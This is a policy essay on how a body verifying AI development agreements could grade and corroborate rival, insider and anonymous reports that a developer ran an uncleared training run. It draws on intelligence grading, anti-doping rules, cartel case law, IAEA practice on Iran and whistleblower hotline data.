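Reliable people pass on false rumours, and unreliable people sometimes tell the truth. Intelligence services therefore grade the source and the information separately, usually with the Admiralty system, which takes its name from the department that once ran the British navy. Some sports bodies now use it for doping reports. The World Karate Federation's *Policy for Gathering Anti-Doping Intelligence* gives these grades:

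| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably accurate |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly accurate |
| D | Usually unreliable | 4 | Possibly inaccurate |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Probably inaccurate |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | Accuracy unknown |

The federation's staff first grade the source on its authenticity, competence and past record. They then ask whether the information is logical and agrees with what they already know. They give the information a 1 only if other independent sources confirm it.

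The engineer who wrote Report 2 has never reported anything before, so her reliability is graded F. Her claim that A has started a large run makes sense and fits the evaluator's statement that A did not ask for clearance, so the information is graded 3 and the report F3. The grade rises to F2 when A's scheduling records show a very large block of computing. It does not reach F1, because no independent source has confirmed that the block was a training run and not a series of tests.

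An F means that staff have no basis for judging the source, so it is not worse than an E. It will be the most common grade in AI cases, since most insiders report only once. The letter grade is more useful for companies, which may send several reports over the years and so build up a record.

Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (2019), criticised scales like this one for vague wording that different people read differently. "Probably accurate" could mean 60% to one handler and 90% to another. The scales also don't account for the source's interest, so a rival with a good record would get a grade of B even when it stood to gain a great deal. And a handler who does not ask where each report came from may think that B's letter and the engineer's statement corroborate each other, and raise both grades, when both rest on one conversation.

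### The anti-doping standard for 2027

WADA's *International Standard for Intelligence and Investigations* (2025) will give anti-doping organisations a common rule on when a report obliges them to investigate. WADA's executive committee adopted the standard on 5 December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The standard distinguishes raw information from intelligence. Raw information is anything that nobody has verified or evaluated, including phone calls, press articles and anonymous messages. Intelligence is what staff produce by analysing it. An accusation from a rival athlete therefore starts as raw information, like any other tip. WADA suggests judging reliability by the nature of the source, the circumstances in which the information arrived, and whether anything supports it. The standard does not list the source's interest as a separate factor, but it would be hard to leave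 out of the first two. For example, if the manager of the second-placed team sends a tip about a cyclist on the eve of the last stage, both the source and the timing should prompt questions.

An anti-doping organisation must investigate when it has "reasonable cause" to believe that somebody may have broken the rules. WADA explains this as a credible and justifiable basis, more than a hunch or speculation but less than conclusive proof. The organisation must record its decision either way, so a reviewer can later see why it dropped a case. Investigators must look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide* reports that more than 600 athletes and athlete commissions answered a consultation on the changes, and that most agreed the new threshold would help make investigations fair and justified.

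Anti-doping organisations can use information that falls short of reasonable cause to decide whom to test, and WADA advises them to follow up raw information that could lead to evidence. If an investigation ends without a case, the organisation must give its reasons in writing to WADA and to the athlete's federation and national agency. It must also consider whether what it learned could guide later work.

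An AI triage body could adopt this test almost unchanged. But WADA does not give a probability for reasonable cause, and staff who read "credible" as "from somebody we trust" might reject every report from a rival. Rough numbers for the running case help show where to set the threshold.

### The running case in odds

Every input below is invented for illustration. Nobody has measured how often AI developers break such agreements or how often their rivals report breaches that did not happen.

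Suppose that before any report arrives, there is a 5% chance that A is in breach, or odds of 1 to 19. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if A is in breach divided by the probability of seeing it if A is not.

Suppose an insider at A with nothing to gain has a 0.30 chance of reporting a breach if there is one, and a 0.01 chance of mistakenly reporting one if there is none. Her report is 30 times as likely if there is a breach, so it raises the odds of a breach from 1:19 to 30:19, a probability of about 61%.

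A reporter linked to B also has a 0.30 chance of reporting a real breach, but because B gains from the accusation, the chance that she reports one when nothing has happened is 0.06. The ratio is 5, so the odds become 5 to 19, or 21%. The rival's report still quadruples the probability that A is in breach, but the insider's report raises it much more.

A second report from somebody linked to a rival multiplies the odds of a breach by 5 again if it is independent of the first, which gives 25 to 19, or 57%. If the second reporter only repeats what the first one told her, her report is equally likely whether or not A is in breach, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 21%.

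Finally, suppose that the triage body has the first rival-linked report and then obtains a neutral record of A's computing that shows a very large block of work. Such a block might have an 80% chance of appearing if A were in breach and a 10% chance if it were not, since A sometimes runs large tests. The block is then eight times as likely under a violation, so the odds of a violation rise to 40 to 19, or 68%, which is higher than a second accuser would have taken them. If the record had shown no such block, the odds would have fallen by a factor of 4.5, taking the probability down to 5.5%, roughly where it was before anybody complained.

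These results depend heavily on the inputs. If companies in the agreement almost never cheat and the starting probability is 1%, one rival-linked report raises it only to about 5%. If B watches A closely enough to notice and report 60% of real breaches, the ratio is 10 and the same report gives 34%. If B is reckless and the chance of a false report is 0.15, the ratio is 2 and the probability is under 10%. A triage body would not know these figures when it opened. It could estimate some of them after a few years by recording how each type of report turned out, though it would not know how many of the unsubstantiated reports were true.

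### When to act

Let *p* be the probability that A is in breach, C the harm from taking a step against an innocent company, and L the harm from missing a real violation. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × C if the body acts and *p* × L if it does nothing. It should act when the second figure is larger, which is when *p* exceeds C/(C + L).

In this example, L is 20 units. A records request takes some of A's staff time, so C is 2 and the threshold is 2/22, or 9%. An inspection interrupts work and exposes plans, so C is 10 and the threshold is 10/30, or 33%.

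| Evidence | Odds | Probability | Step justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% | None |
| One rival-linked report | 5 to 19 | 21% | Records request |
| The same report and an echo of it | 5 to 19 | 21% | Records request |
| Two independent rival-linked reports | 25 to 19 | 57% | Inspection |
| One disinterested insider | 30 to 19 | 61% | Inspection |
| One rival-linked report and a neutral compute record | 40 to 19 | 68% | Inspection |

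Report 1, the letter from B's lawyers, justifies a records request, and so does Report 2. Together they justify nothing more, because B has said that its information came from the engineer. Report 3, the three anonymous messages, is harder to assess. The probability could be as high as 61% if a worried employee of A wrote even one of them, but it is no more than 21% if somebody at B wrote all three. The inspection threshold lies between those figures, so the body should question the senders and read A's records before deciding on a visit.

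Suppose the body instead had one threshold for every step. If it chose 33%, it would never ask A for records on a single rival's word, and so would never find the record that raises the probability to 68%. A real breach could stay hidden because the body would need evidence from the records to justify asking for them. If it chose 9%, B's letter alone would send inspectors to A. At the 21% probability of a breach that the letter supports, an inspection's expected harm is 7.9 units and the expected loss it avoids is 4.2, so inspecting would do more harm than good on average. B would also gain more from a false letter if a letter alone could trigger an inspection. False reports would become more common, and the probability of a breach given a letter would fall below 21%.

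The rule simplifies by assuming that taking the step prevents the whole loss. A records request might catch only half of real breaches. It would then prevent a loss of 10, and the threshold would rise to 2/12, or 17%. One rival-linked report would still meet it. L also grows while a secret run continues. If it doubled to 40, the threshold for an inspection would fall to 20%, and the first report would just reach it. The body should therefore set its cost and loss figures before any case arrives, or A and B will argue over the numbers instead of the evidence.

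Ordering A to halt the run would cost far more than an inspection if A were innocent. With C at 60 and L at 20, the threshold is 75%, which none of the evidence in the table reaches. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar ladder for ambiguous findings, starting with requests for clarification and moving through focused investigation to more intrusive checks. It reserves precautionary pauses for extreme cases because of their high economic cost.

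### Independent reports and echoes

Reports 1, 2 and 3 total five documents. If each were an independent report from a rival-linked source, the odds of a breach would be 3,125 to 19, and the body could be more than 99% sure that A was in breach. If all five trace back to one remark by one of the engineer's former colleagues, the probability of a breach is still 21%.

Similar wording in the three anonymous messages does not settle whether they corroborate one another, since honest witnesses can share a draft, and people who saw nothing can describe the same rumour in their own words. Corroboration depends on how each sender came to know, so the body should ask each one separately for a detail the others would not have, such as the job's name or the night the cooling system was changed over. If all three messages give the same wrong start date, the senders probably took it from one another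 or from a common source.

Reports from separate sources may still not be independent. For the calculation, two reports are independent only if, assuming A is innocent, one false report would not make the second more likely. If B wanted to accuse A falsely, it could give five people five different details to report. Two reports from B's staff therefore add less than the value in the table, whatever their contents, unless the body can rule out coordination at B. A report from a supplier or a third developer would add more.

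Circular reporting happens when one source's claim arrives by several routes and is mistaken for independent confirmation. The best-known case involves Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer with the code name Curveball. He arrived in Germany in 1999, sought asylum and told German intelligence that Iraq had lorry-mounted factories for biological weapons. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, but mostly kept American officers from questioning him. The agency divided his claims among nearly a hundred reports and circulated them.

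In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that four sources had described mobile biological weapons factories in Iraq. The Silberman-Robb commission on US intelligence found in 2005 that the official judgement had rested almost entirely on one of them, the Iraqi defector Rafid al-Janabi, codenamed Curveball. Another of the four was a defector introduced by an Iraqi exile group. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled him a fabricator before the speech, but his report stayed in circulation without the warning. Invading forces found no mobile factories, and al-Janabi admitted to the *Guardian* in 2011 that he had made them up to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

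Satellite images of one site had shown a wall across the route the lorries would have had to take, but analysts attributed it to Iraqi deception. Someone who can explain away every contrary finding is no longer testing the claim. Before asking for A's records, a triage body could guard against this by writing down which result would lead it to close the file.

### One firm's word against another's

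Courts have had to decide how much an interested party's statement proves. In *JFE Engineering v Commission* (2004, available on BAILII), the European Commission had accused European and Japanese makers of steel tubes for the oil industry of agreeing to keep out of each other's home markets. Its most important evidence was a set of written statements by Mr Verluca, chairman of a subsidiary of the French producer Vallourec, who admitted the agreement. Four Japanese producers denied it.

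The EU's Court of First Instance found Verluca highly credible. He spoke for his company, Vallourec, had attended the meetings himself, and had time to reflect before writing. His admission also went against Vallourec's interests, since the Commission was already investigating the company. Even so, the Court held that when several other companies accused of the same cartel dispute one company's admission, that admission needs support from other evidence to be adequate proof against them. Because Verluca was so reliable, the Court required less corroboration. If other evidence confirmed that the agreement existed and some of its details, his statement alone might prove the rest.

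Some of that evidence came from Vallourec's internal notes from 1990, which mentioned rules meant to keep Japanese producers out. The Court accepted that one company's notes counted for less against the others, but it still used them. They were several years older than the investigation, so Vallourec had no reason to write them for the Commission's benefit. Verluca had also listed a meeting in Cannes on 16 March 1994. Nippon Steel denied the agreement, but its own answers showed that its manager for tube exports had travelled to Cannes from 14 to 17 March, and it could not explain the trip. A claim that includes dates and places can be checked against the other side's records in this way, unlike a claim such as "A has started a run".

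The Court largely upheld the Commission's decision, but according to a European Court of Justice press release, the lower court did not find the cartel's full duration proven. A panel deciding A's case might similarly find that the run took place but not that it began as early as B claimed.

The Court of Justice returned to the subject in a 2013 judgment on electrical switchgear, reproduced on the legal site lagen.nu. Toshiba argued that statements from companies seeking leniency (a lower fine or none in return for cooperation) could not corroborate one another, and that only documents from the time of the cartel could do so. The Court disagreed, holding that no fixed rule determines which type of evidence may support another and that the only test is whether the evidence is credible. It allowed a vague statement by the Japanese company Fuji to support a much fuller account from the engineering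 group ABB, though it accepted that Fuji's statement had limited value.

Mitsubishi, another of the accused companies, objected that a company seeking immunity does not really speak against its own interests. The Court replied that such a company could lose immunity if it gave inaccurate information, and that its admission exposed it to claims for damages. That answer is reasonable, but it doesn't show that two applicants are independent, because each has a motive to describe the cartel that the authority already suspects.

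Unlike Verluca's statements, B's letter accuses only A and can only help B, so on the Court's reasoning it would need more corroboration. If B wrote that A had started an uncleared run and that B had then started one of its own, the admission would be against B's interests, and the letter would deserve more weight.

The Commission also rewards evidence that needs little support. According to Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, a company's reduced fine depends on how much its evidence adds to the case, and the Commission judges this partly by how much corroboration the evidence needs from other sources. A triage body that puts the most checkable files first rewards the same quality without paying anyone.

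### Rodchenkov and the Russian athletes

Grigory Rodchenkov ran Moscow's anti-doping laboratory until 2015, when he moved to the United States. He said he had prepared a cocktail of steroids for Russian athletes and that officials had swapped their urine samples for clean ones during the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. The International Olympic Committee used his account, along with forensic work, to punish 43 athletes.

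In February 2018, the Court of Arbitration for Sport decided 39 appeals. It upheld 28 in full for lack of sufficient evidence, and in the other 11 it found that the athletes had broken the rules. The Court requires "comfortable satisfaction", which is more than a balance of probabilities but less than the proof needed in a criminal trial. It applied that standard to each athlete separately, so proof that a scheme existed was not enough to show that a particular athlete had taken part.

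The cross-country skier Alexander Legkov was among those who won. Rodchenkov had not seen him take the cocktail or hand over clean urine, and the panel gave his uncorroborated statements about Legkov little weight. The bobsledder Alexander Zubkov lost. Laboratory measurements, which did not depend on Rodchenkov's credibility, showed more salt in Zubkov's samples than a healthy person's urine could contain. Rodchenkov had described how staff added salt to the substituted urine to make it match the original.

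Rodchenkov had confessed to a leading part in the fraud, against his own interests, but he also depended on American protection and had fallen out with the people he accused. The panels could leave most doubts about his motives unresolved by asking what else connected each athlete to the scheme. The Court's secretary general said that the rulings did not declare the 28 innocent. Some of them may well have been guilty, and the Court risked letting them escape punishment so as not to punish anyone on one witness's word.

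### How inspectors tested information about Iran

Nuclear inspectors face a problem closer to the triage body's, because much of their information about a suspect state comes from its adversaries. In 2005 a member state told the International Atomic Energy Agency about documents suggesting that Iran had worked on a nuclear weapon. The file contained more than a thousand pages of letters, reports and drawings, as well as videos.

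An annex to the IAEA's November 2011 report on Iran explained that the agency took the file seriously because its contents were technically complex, fitted together, and included the kind of everyday working letters a real programme produces (IAEA, 2011). Agency staff met several times with the state that had supplied the file, asked what forensic tests it had carried out, and pressed it about its underlying sources. They compared the file with information from more than ten other states, including records of purchases, travel and payments. They also used satellite images and published articles, and interviewed people who had been involved, among them a leading figure in the secret network that had sold nuclear technology to Iran. The agency judged the information "overall, credible" because it was consistent in its technical content, its dates, and the people and organisations it named.

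In 2008 Iran responded with a 117-page assessment that called the documents forged but confirmed that some of the people, places and organisations in them were real. The agency cited this in support of its case. Although an admission from the accused is usually strong evidence, a confirmed name adds little unless an outsider could not easily have known it, because a competent forger would also use real names.

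Critics said the checks were less independent than they looked. International Policy Digest's *IAEA Credibility and its Latest Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program* argued that the agency relied mainly on a handful of states with questionable motives, and could check one state's claims only against those of other states that shared the same intelligence. Counting ten states does not rule out this kind of circular reporting unless it is clear where each got its information. Iran Watch's *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims* reports the Iranian complaint that nobody had produced original documents, only an electronic file, and that the United States had opposed an examination by an independent team.

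Some of the criticism came from former agency officials. Global Issues' *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery* (2014) cites Robert Kelley, a former senior inspector, on a two-page document about a device for starting a nuclear chain reaction. Kelley said that Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head until 2009, had judged that it lacked credibility. It had no identifiable source, no official markings, and no chain of custody (a record of who has held a document since its creation). ElBaradei resisted pressure from the United States and European governments to publish the material in 2009, and his successor published it two years later. Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011) reports that a former inspector rejected another claim, based on information from member states, that Iran had built a chamber for testing weapon components.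 The scientist whom news reports linked to the chamber also denied the claim.

Four years later, after the IAEA had held talks with Iran and visited sites, its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work on a nuclear explosive device. Some work continued afterwards, but not as part of a coordinated effort. The agency found no sign of a secret nuclear fuel cycle beyond what Iran had declared late, and nothing it could trace directly to the weapon designs the network might have supplied. The process for making uranium salts described in the original file was technically flawed and of lower quality than what Iran already had.

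The 2015 assessment treats the accusation as separate claims, some of which held up better than others. It is not a fully independent test of the 2011 assessment, because the same agency wrote both, partly from the same information. In 2011 the agency's own staff measured 19.8 kilograms less uranium at a laboratory than Iran had declared, but a later review concluded that the gap was within the margin of error. A triage body that found a gap in A's computing records would need to know how large such gaps normally are before treating it as support for B.

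### Neutral evidence about an AI developer

For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent of the salt in Zubkov's samples is a record of what its computers did. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on each server's power supply to count the hours its chips worked, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to protect the meters. The developer would then match those hours to the jobs it had declared. If the unexplained hours were too few for a forbidden run, the developer would have shown that no such run took place on those machines.

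Power records can show that A ran something very large, but the dispute with B is about whether it was training or testing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that it would be difficult to tell one kind of work from another by power consumption alone if the company wanted to hide the difference. Temporary access to the code would help, as would repeating a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and checking whether the results match. A developer might also spread a run across several smaller sites, so records from A's main cluster alone could miss it.

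Both papers are mainly about agreements between states, which could go to great lengths to cheat. A company with a few thousand employees, ordinary suppliers and a published address for its data centre is probably easier to check. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if governments allowed it, but that most other methods needed years of research. Baker and colleagues also consider many of the technologies unbuilt or untested. In late 2026 the useful records are the ones companies keep for their own purposes: scheduling logs, cloud invoices, electricity bills and purchase orders. No published agreement obliges a developer to show them to an outsider when a rival complains.

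Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with access to its systems, could say whether a run was training and whether anyone had approved it. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having them, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. These evaluators, and the external auditors that the White House Accord requires, will each learn a great deal about one company, but that knowledge can help corroborate an allegation only if their contracts allow them to answer questions from a triage body.

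Such an evaluator would be independent of B but not entirely of A, which decides what she sees and may decide whether to renew her contract. If she says the run was uncleared, her evidence is strong, because she risks her position by saying it. If she says everything was in order, the body should ask which systems she could examine.

Interviews need no new technology. Baker and colleagues list who would know about an undeclared run on a known cluster: the engineers who worked on it, the managers who ordered it, the people running the cluster, and anyone who had altered another job to hide the run. They suggest that employees visit the verifier's office regularly, so that nobody stands out by going there. Scher and Thiergart think interviews are likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how well the people involved can lie.

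The doubt matters less in the running case, since a company that needed fifty engineers to lie consistently would be taking a large risk. But if A's managers briefed all fifty together, their identical answers would count as one account. Interviewers should speak to them separately, before A circulates an explanation, and ask about small details such as who was on call that weekend.

### True reports that nobody else can confirm

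Some true reports will never be corroborated. The engineer's former colleague may have been one of three people who knew the purpose of the run, and the other two may be loyal to A. Or A may have put false entries in its records before locking them with a hash. Under the invented figures, 21 of every 100 lone rival-linked reports are true. Among those where A's records show nothing unusual, about one in 18 is true. A body that closes all of these files will be wrong about several of them and won't know which.

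No threshold removes this problem. Lowering the threshold for inspections would catch more real breaches but also send inspectors to more innocent companies. A penalty should require more certainty than an inspection, because an inspection can still show that the suspicion was mistaken. A can therefore be guilty and face no consequence, like some of the 28 Russian athletes.

To limit the damage, the body should record the allegation as unsubstantiated rather than false. The engineer then keeps her protection, and A has no finding against it. If a supplier's invoice surfaces six months later, staff can reopen the file.

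The body could also select A for routine checks more often. That would catch some breaches that the first inquiry missed, but it would let B trigger extra scrutiny of A with every weak accusation. One solution is to check both companies more often for a limited period. A routine records request is a small burden for an honest company, and B would have less to gain from a false report if it had to answer the same questions. The drawback is that an honest B would take on that small burden for reporting a real breach.

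Baker and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers only when somebody can independently confirm their allegations, to discourage invented ones. This would leave unpaid a whistleblower whose true allegation nobody else can confirm, though her report may be the most valuable to the agreement. Paying her on her word alone would encourage the false reports that the condition is meant to prevent. The body could instead cover her legal costs whenever she had reasonable grounds, whatever the outcome.

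When the body closes a file, it should tell the reporter what was missing, without revealing anything about A. If it writes "We could not establish the purpose of the job", she can infer that a job name or a date might reopen the case. It should also warn her not to copy confidential files to get these details, and give her a contact who can advise her on what she may lawfully pass on.

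## Anonymous reports and the accountability of accusers

Staff at the triage body can ask the engineer who signed Report 2 how she knows what she claims. They cannot question anyone about Report 3, which consists of three unsigned messages that could come from three frightened employees of A or from one dishonest employee of B.

### Who knows the author's name

People tend to call a report anonymous whenever the public doesn't know who wrote it, but that covers several arrangements with different consequences.

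| Kind of report | Who knows the author | Can staff ask questions? | Can anyone penalise a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Only the author | No | No |
| Pseudonymous | Only the author, but staff can recognise the same person again | Yes, if the author replies | Only if the name comes out |
| Confidential | One or two people at the triage body | Yes | Yes |
| Named | The triage body and the accused developer | Yes | Yes |

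A pseudonymous reporter uses the same inbox, code name or cryptographic key each time she writes. Staff know no more about her than about an anonymous reporter, but they can ask her questions and notice if she contradicts herself.

Report 1 becomes a named report once the body tells A who sent it. Report 2 is confidential. Report 3 is anonymous, and would become pseudonymous if the senders opened an inbox. A reporter can give up some protection later by revealing her name, but she can't get it back.

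### Why accept anonymous reports?

Retaliation is the main reason for anonymity. More than half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered it. A ban on reprisals helps an engineer only after she has lost her job, and then she has to prove why she lost it. According to NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), employers that use NAVEX's reporting software confirmed only 16% of the retaliation complaints they resolved in 2025. That figure may reflect weak complaints or, because the employers were judging themselves, a reluctance to find against their own managers. Either way, an engineer at A can't count on winning a retaliation complaint.

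Confidentiality would protect her if everyone who handled her report were careful and no court ordered the body to disclose it, but she may doubt that either condition will hold. The field is small, so she might also have met the handler at a conference, or expect one of the technical reviewers to be working for A in two years.

But the small field also weakens the case for anonymity. If only three people at A knew the purpose of the run, A will suspect all three even if the report is unsigned. Anonymity therefore protects a reporter least when few people share her knowledge, which is also when her report is most valuable. It still gives her some protection, because A can't easily dismiss three engineers in the middle of a run and would struggle to justify singling out one of them.

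Only 13% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers sought anonymity. This may be because most people can do without it, or because people who stay anonymous rarely end up on public lists of notable whistleblowers. Nobody can count the people who would have reported anonymously but had no way to do so. Stubben and Welch (2020) explain in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* that an employee without the option might keep quiet, for example, because her supervisor may be part of the problem or because she may not want anyone to associate her with what follows.

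### Why distrust them?

One objection to anonymous reports is that nobody can question the sender. The dispute over Report 3 is about whether the senders have first-hand knowledge, and the text alone can't settle it. An inbox that lets staff write back solves much of this problem, provided the sender checks it again.

Anonymous reporters risk nothing by lying, but confidential reporters may not risk much more, since a lie is so hard to prove. A verification body can also limit the effect of anonymous reports without proving any of them false, by letting them trigger only its mildest steps.

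The remaining objection to anonymous reports is harder to answer, because someone at B can claim to work for A. B's recent recruits from A can supply the names of buildings, teams and computing clusters to make the claim convincing. An honest insider who wants to stay hidden will leave out the details that would distinguish her from an impostor. If the body discounts all anonymous reports to protect itself against B, it also discounts those from A's honest employees. This problem arises only in channels that rivals can use, and the available research on hotlines doesn't measure it.

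### What hotline data show

NAVEX, a US company that sells reporting hotlines and case-management software, publishes the largest set of figures. Its 2026 edition covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025, and includes only organisations with at least ten reports that year (Morrison 2026, *Benchmarking*). The company has an interest in showing that hotlines work, and its customers are not a random sample of employers.

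At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Employers found 34% of anonymous reports to be at least partly correct, compared with 50% of named reports. Both rates have hardly changed since 2023.

The gap is probably wider than in these figures, because NAVEX leaves out cases that employers closed for "insufficient information", and reports from people who can't be questioned are more likely to be closed for that reason. If an employer received 100 anonymous reports, closed 30 for lack of information and confirmed 34% of the rest, it would have confirmed only about 24 of the 100.

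Anonymity may not explain the whole gap, though. Web reports are more often anonymous than phone reports (71% against 50%), yet employers confirm a larger share of them (39% against 33%). The subject of a report and the amount of detail the form asks for may matter as much as whether people give their names. An unconfirmed report is not necessarily a lie, and NAVEX's categories do not separate honest mistakes from inventions.

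The best evidence on malicious reports comes from company surveys that HTW Chur, a Swiss university, has run since 2018 with EQS Group, which sells reporting systems. The *Whistleblowing Report 2018* (2018) covered 364 Swiss companies and found that allowing anonymous reports had no effect on the number of abusive ones. But only 11% of the companies had a reporting channel, so the finding may rest on a few dozen of them. The *Whistleblowing Report 2019* (2019) extended the survey to Britain, Germany and France, with 1,392 companies in all.

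EQS Group's *4 in 10 companies exposed to misconduct in their organization* (2025) reports on a 2025 survey of 2,200 companies in seven countries. It defines an abusive report as one intended to damage the reputation of a company or a person. Abusive reports made up 10% of all reports, whether or not the company allowed anonymity. The companies considered 61% of reports relevant and substantial.

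The survey compares companies that allow anonymity with companies that don't, rather than anonymous reports with signed ones, and a company that expects malicious reports may be less likely to allow anonymity. The companies also decided for themselves which reports were abusive, and a company isn't a neutral judge of the motives behind a complaint against it. Still, if anonymity attracted many liars, there should have been some difference between the two groups of companies.

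Stubben and Welch used NAVEX's data for a more careful study of nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed American companies. They could not see names or the text of the reports. After they controlled for related differences between companies, those that received more reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), their summary of an earlier draft on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that a one standard deviation increase in use of the reporting channel was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years. The most likely explanation is that managers learned of problems early enough to fix them. This supports having a channel, but it doesn't show how many of the reports were true.

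A rival usually knows things second-hand. In *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?*, Stubben and Welch (2019) found that second-hand reports are often credible and are less likely than first-hand ones to be self-serving, presumably because people who report first-hand are often complaining about their own treatment. The finding about self-interest doesn't carry over to B, whose second-hand report about its rival A is highly self-serving.

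None of this research has a category for competitors. NAVEX distinguishes employees from third parties such as customers and suppliers, who send about a tenth of the reports and have 33% of them confirmed. A rival who wrote openly would be counted as a third party, and one who posed as an employee would be counted as an employee. Most of the reports also concern colleagues and managers. Stubben and Welch classified 54.9% of their reports as human resources matters and 0.7% as accounting, so even the most relevant figures describe a different kind of accusation from B's.

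### Two statuses at UK Anti-Doping

UKAD's *Whistleblower Policy* (2020) lets people begin anonymously and gives them reasons to come forward later.

1. Someone contacts UKAD by email or WhatsApp, or through an encrypted form or hotline that the charity Crimestoppers runs. That person is now an "informant" and can stay anonymous.
2. An informant who wants more protection leaves contact details or writes to the intelligence staff directly.
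3. UKAD's director of operations decides whether to offer the status of "whistleblower". He or she considers, among other things, whether the information is precise, whether other evidence could support it, whether a hearing would force the person's name into the open, and whether the information is worth the danger to the person and their family.
4. Both sides sign an agreement. The whistleblower gets a named contact, who can also help with keeping their identity secret after the case ends, and may receive news of the investigation.
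5. In return, the whistleblower must keep the arrangement secret and ask permission before doing anything connected with the investigation. If UKAD learns that they knowingly lied, it ends the agreement immediately.

Only the intelligence team, the director of operations and, if necessary, the chief executive may learn the whistleblower's name, unless the whistleblower agrees in writing or the law requires disclosure.

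A rival could pass through all five steps, because none of the factors in step 3 covers what the person would gain. An AI triage body could easily add that factor. Step 5 is a better defence than it looks. If B had encouraged an engineer at A to report, it might also want her to copy files about A's plans while the case was open. Under the step 5 agreement, she would need the body's permission before collecting anything. She could break the agreement, but she could not then claim that she thought the body wanted the files.

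### Tips through a lawyer

The SEC accepts anonymous tips, but an anonymous whistleblower who wants an award must use a lawyer. The whistleblower fills in the tip form, signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to the lawyer, who checks her passport or driving licence. The lawyer sends the SEC a version without her name and keeps the signed original. The whistleblower must agree beforehand, irrevocably, that the lawyer will hand over the original within seven days if the SEC suspects her of knowingly lying. She must also identify herself to the SEC before it pays her.

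Reporting to the SEC through a lawyer lets a person withhold her name from the regulator without being anonymous to everyone. The lawyer, who owes her a duty of confidentiality, knows who she is, can pass questions to her, and can confirm that two tips come from two people. A liar would have to deceive the lawyer as well as the SEC, and would leave a signed document behind.

B could most easily get around the arrangement by paying the lawyer. A lawyer whom B hired to represent an engineer at A would have reason to please B as well as protect the engineer, and might avoid asking how B and the engineer met. The triage body should therefore keep a panel of lawyers, pay them from the members' fixed fees and let the reporter choose one. Most engineers could not otherwise afford a lawyer, and the AI agreement might not offer a reward that could cover the lawyer's fees.

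### Secure inboxes and conditional confidentiality

The International Testing Agency (ITA) uses a web platform from EQS that turns an anonymous report into a pseudonymous one. A reporter who sets up a mailbox chooses a password and receives a case number, and can then return from any device to read and answer questions. On the ITA's email, text and WhatsApp channels, the conversation stays open automatically. Reporters must agree not to impersonate anyone.

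An inbox helps only if senders check it. At the median NAVEX organisation, reporters returned to 31% of anonymous reports in 2025, up from 26% the year before but below the peak of 36% in 2019. If each of the three senders of Report 3 had a 31% chance of returning, independently of the others, there would be about a two in three chance that at least one would return. The body could improve the odds by using the confirmation page to tell every sender to return on a set day for questions.

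An impostor can answer questions too, so the best questions are about recent events. The engineer who moved to B left A four months ago, so she can tell B the names of A's clusters but not which one failed last Thursday. B would need a current source inside A to answer that, and if it has one, the three messages may be true even though B arranged them.

The ITA promises reporters confidentiality, but if it establishes that someone reported "malicious or knowingly false information", that person loses the policy's protections. The ITA can then reveal their identity to outside parties who need to know, with the stated purpose of stopping those parties from pursuing a false lead. It says it will try to warn the reporter.

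The wording is too broad for an AI agreement, because a report can be malicious and true. An engineer who hates her old manager and correctly reports an uncleared run could conclude from the rule that her feelings might get her name disclosed. The condition should cover only reports that the author knew were false, and somebody other than the handler should decide whether she knew.

The threat of exposure deters only people who have given their names, so lying is riskier for confidential reporters than for anonymous ones. A liar who reads the policy will stay anonymous, and an honest but nervous engineer may do the same for fear of being wrongly judged a liar. The SEC's arrangement partly avoids this problem because anonymous reporters who lie can also be identified.

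### Sealing a report until another arrives

Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic described a different solution in *Information Escrows* (2012). The engineer deposits her report with a neutral escrow agent, who keeps it sealed and unread unless somebody else deposits a report about the same conduct. If that happens, both reports go to the triage body together.

Holding a report until someone else accuses the same person is attractive because no one has to be the only accuser. Callisto, an American non-profit, began offering this service on college campuses in 2015 for reports of sexual assault. A student could record what had happened and ask the system to send the record to the college only if another student named the same person.

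An escrow that waits for a second report can miss cases that an ordinary inbox would catch. Suppose three people at A know about the run, and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports is 66%, but the chance that at least two do is only 22%. The escrow would have to raise each person's chance of reporting from 30% to 61% to bring in as many cases as the inbox. It might do that for people who are very afraid of being the only one to report. The run could also be over before the second report arrived.

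Rivals can exploit a system that holds each report until another matches it by planting the second report. Suppose an engineer at company A sees something she isn't sure about and deposits a note, on the understanding that it will go no further unless a colleague reports the same thing. Company B, a rival, then submits a vague claim about a large training run at A. The system matches the two, and the verification body receives what look like reports from two independent witnesses, although the engineer had serious doubts and B invented the other witness.

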